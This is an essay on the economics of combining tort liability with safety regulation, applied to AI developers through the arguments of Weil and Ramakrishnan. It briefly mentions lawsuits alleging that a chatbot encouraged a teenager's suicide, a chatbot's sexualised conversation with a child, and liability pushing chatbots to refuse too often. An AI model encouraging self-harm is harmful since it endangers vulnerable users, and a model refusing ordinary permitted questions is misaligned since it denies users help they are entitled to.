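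Victims' own behaviour is another reason to use liability and regulation together. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, give an example in which an injurer can prevent a fatal accident for 20, the victim can prevent it for 40, and the injurer would owe the victim's family 100 if it happened. An injurer who expects the victim to do nothing will spend the 20 to avoid owing 100. But no payment can compensate the person who dies, so the victim has a strong reason to spend the 40, and an injurer who expects this spends nothing. Either outcome can sustain itself, and the second costs twice as much as the first. Both sides may also rely on each other and do nothing. Requiring the injurer to take care removes the problem, whatever the victim does.

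They suggest that this is why drivers usually stop at pedestrian crossings in parts of the United States and Canada, while pedestrians in Italy and Israel wait until the road is clear, although the liability rules are much the same. Their evidence is anecdotal. In a later paper, *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019) study negligence where victims can limit their exposure to a danger and receive only partial compensation. They find that regulation can make a higher and more efficient negligence standard possible, and that the safety standard should then be below the negligence standard. Kolstad and colleagues also conclude that the safety standard should be the lower of the two, but D'Antoni and Tabbach's reasons don't depend on uncertainty about what courts will decide.

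In *Joint Use of Liability and Regulation in Environmental Law* (2017), Michel, Romano and Zannini justify using both for environmental harm on the grounds that it is hard to prove what caused the harm and that regulators can be short-sighted. Governments may combine liability and regulation for many reasons, so the fact that they often do is weak evidence for any one reason.

### Evidence

No experiment or field study seems to have tested the model directly. Bentata's *Liability as a complement to environmental regulation* (2014) examines France, but the joint use of liability and regulation is a broader subject than what firms believe about an uncertain legal standard. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed court decisions, which are evidence of how judges treat regulations but not of what firms expected beforehand.

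The most useful test would be to study firms that already comfortably exceed a new safety standard. Kolstad and colleagues predict that these firms will take still more care. If lenient courts merely raise the care they require to the new minimum, these firms should not change their behavior. A researcher would have to separate the predicted effect from other reasons for taking more care, such as fear that the regulator will soon demand more, and would need a case in which the safety standard changed while liability stayed the same.

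## What does the result imply for AI liability and regulation?

A company that releases an AI system today has little idea how much care a court will expect of it. Tort law lets injured people sue for damages, and according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers. Judges in California tell jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A developer can't work out from that instruction how many weeks to spend testing a chatbot, or whether it may release one that still fails some tests.

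Lawsuits could eventually clarify how much care AI developers must take. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him to do so and that the company rushed it to market over the objections of its safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it tested the system thoroughly and took reasonable steps. A verdict would give other developers some idea of how much testing is enough. But Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five similar cases, and a settlement sets no legal standard. In one of the five, a federal trial judge had ruled that a chatbot is a product, which would expose its maker to products liability, a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Developers therefore have to guess both which rule applies and how much care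 it requires.

Kolstad and colleagues had this kind of situation in mind when they wrote about genetic engineering, and their model suggests adding a safety standard. Ramakrishnan also wants regulation, but for other reasons. He cites Shavell's 1984 model and a textbook by Ulen and Robert Cooter on the economics of bankruptcy.

Under this model, AI developers could take too little care or too much. Great uncertainty reduces care, but a large remaining risk increases it, because the firm gains more by escaping liability. The firm with a standard deviation of 30 took too little care when the optimum left an expected loss of $20,000, because an extra dollar of care at x* saved it only 77 cents. If the optimum left $60,000 instead, that dollar would save $1.30, and the firm would take too much care. AI may be closer to the second case, since the UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Ramakrishnan,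 found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. This reasoning applies only to harms that the developer could pay for, so it gives no reason to think that developers take enough care to prevent catastrophes.

The model is also relevant to an argument against regulating AI. Weil (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Liability* that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation and argued that AI norms are too new for anyone to rely on existing tort law. If unsettled norms make negligence unreliable, that is a reason to consider a safety standard and a poor reason to suspend regulation as well.

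### Would strict liability solve the problem?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance and tort law, would drop the negligence test. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger, to which strict liability already applies. In his summary of his article *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that current law requires victims to prove negligence. By 2026 he was proposing strict liability with compulsory insurance requirements that increase with a system's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to a talk announcement from Harvard (2026).

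Weil proposes an unusual use of punitive damages. No court can collect full compensation for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so Weil would have courts collect it earlier, from smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an AI system injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm, and releasing it also carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe was $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages, or 200 times what they lost.

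Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. Where a threat comes without warning from smaller incidents, he doubts that the prospect of liability is enough, and he isn't sure that any politically viable policy would do much better.

Weil also concedes, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might eliminate the warning accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. In the example, a developer that found a cheap way to prevent the 100 injuries would avoid paying $2.01 billion, but society might still face the same 0.2% risk. His remedy is to make punitive damages depend heavily on whether the steps that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. A court would then have to judge how the two kinds of accident are related, even though one of them has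 never happened.

Under strict liability the developer has no standard of care to guess, so Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's argument for regulation no longer applies. Any regulation that Weil wants in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has to rest on Shavell's grounds, that some developers could not pay and some victims could not sue. Weil addresses both problems through liability, with an insurance requirement that increases the amount a developer can pay and punitive damages that stand in for the lawsuits that could not succeed after a catastrophe. He also considers what other policies might fill the remaining gaps.

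Some uncertainty would remain. A court that put the risk of catastrophe at 0.02% would award each victim $2 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $200 million. Errors in estimating this risk do less harm than errors about the standard of care. A firm that can pay and expects courts to be right on average still has the right incentive, because no small increase in care suddenly frees it from paying.

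The boundary of strict liability is a bigger problem. If strict liability covers only abnormally dangerous capabilities, someone has to decide which capabilities qualify. Ramakrishnan asks how a court should classify a system that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. A developer near the boundary would again have to guess which side it is on. Weil would have the authorities announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first case arises. That would reduce uncertainty about which rule applies, but not about where its boundary lies.

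### The case for keeping negligence

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about which AI failures a developer can be found negligent for. Ramakrishnan quotes Weil as arguing that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a system can itself be negligent. He cites an English judge's remark that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all.

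Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger legal argument on this point, but for the 1990 model it matters more that two specialists disagree. If Weil is right, developers can expect courts to be lenient towards the least predictable failures, and they will take too little care. If Ramakrishnan is right, it is hard to forecast whether a jury will think they should have released the system at all. A developer that cannot tell which of them is right has even more reason to be unsure how a court would rule.

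Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI systems provide benefits that their developers are not paid for. For example, a developer might have to decide how freely a chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the chatbot refuse too often, because refusals mostly hurt other users, not the developer. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, recommends subsidising beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing that question.

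The same objection applies to the 1990 model, where the firm bears the whole cost of its care. Suppose each dollar the firm spends on care also costs users 50 cents in lost usefulness. The social optimum in the running example then falls from 32.2 to 24.1. A firm that expects courts to require 24.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 30, takes 26.1. This is already too much care, and a safety standard that raised it further would make the outcome worse. The case for regulating precautions that consist of refusing requests is therefore weaker than it would seem from the uncertainty alone. The case is stronger for precautions that users hardly notice, such as protecting an AI system from theft.

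Negligence also has an advantage when a developer could not pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system might cause $200 billion of damage. The costs to society and to the developer follow from his figures:

| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Chance of catastrophe | Regime plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
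|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, a developer that was sure a court would accept the advanced regime would choose it, because it would pay $50 million and owe nothing more. On Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence gives the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, though he calls the incentive significant. That regime costs $200 million, and a developer that did nothing would expect to lose only $100 million. The developer would therefore reject the comprehensive regime whatever it expected courts to decide,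 so a regulator would have to require it. Proposition 5's advice to set the standard low assumes that the firm can pay for the harm it does.

Ramakrishnan used to put more trust in liability. In 2024 he wrote a newspaper article calling tort law the best way to regulate AI, arguing that dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged and detailed rules might be premature. The same year, in an article with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, he gave tort law a smaller role. By Weil's account, they thought it should mostly fill gaps until meaningful regulation arrived. Weil disagreed because he thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, the risk that developers impose on others. In 2026 Ramakrishnan says dangerous capabilities are now emerging and regulation is urgent.

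He would still keep liability as a backstop, because so many of the leading experts work for AI companies that a regulator may lack competence or fall under the industry's influence. Schmitz asks why a government that can regulate would also want negligence suits, and this is one answer, since nobody regulating AI knows x*.

### What if liability discourages testing?

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument for regulation is that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that hardly anyone else is in a position to find. The 1990 model leaves this effect out. A developer that investigates the dangers of its system creates evidence that victims can use against it. The results may help to prove that the system caused the harm, and they may show that the developer knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Testing can also help the developer, because it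 is evidence of reasonable care, but Ramakrishnan fears that the discouragement will outweigh this benefit.

He thinks strict liability would not fix this, and might make part of it worse. A developer that releases a system for anyone to download keeps no record of how people use it, while one that provides access through its own servers can keep logs. Victims of a cyberattack will therefore find it harder to show that the attacker used the downloadable system. Under negligence, a jury might offset this advantage by holding the choice of release against the developer. Strict liability removes that possibility, because the developer's reasons for its choice no longer matter.

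In the 1990 model, the court receives evidence about the danger regardless of what the firm does. If the firm could influence that evidence, it could lower its chance of losing without taking more care. At x*, the firm in the running example has a 50% chance of losing and expects to pay $10,000. If skipping a safety test would cut that chance to 30%, the firm would save $4,000 in expected damages, plus the cost of the test.

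A minimum level of care could strengthen this temptation. For the firm with a standard deviation of 30, the best safety standard of 10.4 raises the chance of losing at x* to 65%. If hiding evidence cuts that chance in the same proportion, to 39%, the firm saves $5,200. A regulator that followed Proposition 5 would therefore also have to require testing and disclosure.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) presents a model in which mandatory testing is central. A developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its possible harm to the public more uncertain. The developer chooses too much novelty because it considers only the harm it suffers itself, not the same harm to every household.

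If nobody can test the algorithm before release, a regulator that knows the best level of novelty can forbid anything more novel. This cap is not enough if the developer can first release the algorithm to a small group to learn how harmful it is, because the cap does not give the developer the right incentives to test the algorithm or to withhold a harmful one. Requiring approval before release is not enough either, because developers still create algorithms that are too risky.

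Liability for all harm solves the problem only if the developer can pay, however large the harm. If it cannot, Guerreiro and colleagues find that combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome, provided testing is cheap. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release the algorithm.

This result supports using regulation and liability together, but it doesn't depend on uncertainty about courts. Liability in the model is strict, and it falls short because developers have limited assets, as in Shavell's work. Regulation provides information about the harm, whereas in the 1990 model it sets a minimum level of care. The model assumes that a small trial reveals the harm perfectly, which is optimistic for AI. A trial with a few hundred users might show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it probably wouldn't include anyone trying to build a biological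 weapon.

American legislation so far concerns information more than minimum care. Ramakrishnan describes a California statute that requires large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and a New York statute that requires written safety protocols. By his account, developers write these procedures themselves, so the statutes do not set a safety standard like the one in the 1990 model. They might still affect what courts expect if juries come to treat a developer's published procedures as the minimum it should have done. Developers that foresaw this would have a reason to commit to less in their procedures.

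A low standard would no longer be safe if a legislature made compliance with such a statute a defence against liability. If developers also wrote the procedures they had to comply with, they would in effect choose their own standard of care.

### Harms that nobody can sue over

Negligence law gives some victims of AI no claim, because in most circumstances it recognises no duty to take care to avoid purely emotional or purely financial harm. Ramakrishnan's examples include a chatbot that causes a child severe distress through sexualised conversation, and an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. Victims would also recover little or nothing if a catastrophe bankrupted the developer.

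Kolstad and colleagues would leave such harms to regulation alone, with the safety standard at x*. Ramakrishnan would prefer courts to extend the duty of care, so that developers must take care not to release systems that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, without further proof. That would bring negligence closer to strict liability in these cases and reduce developers' uncertainty.

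If courts did allow these claims, the best safety standard would change. In the running example, it would fall from 32.2 to 10.4 once victims could sue but the results were very unpredictable, and the regulator should drop it as courts became more predictable. If lenient courts merely adopted the regulator's minimum, the standard should instead stay at 32.2 until liability alone produced enough care. A legislature that fixed a standard for AI now would have to choose between these paths before knowing which one the courts would take.
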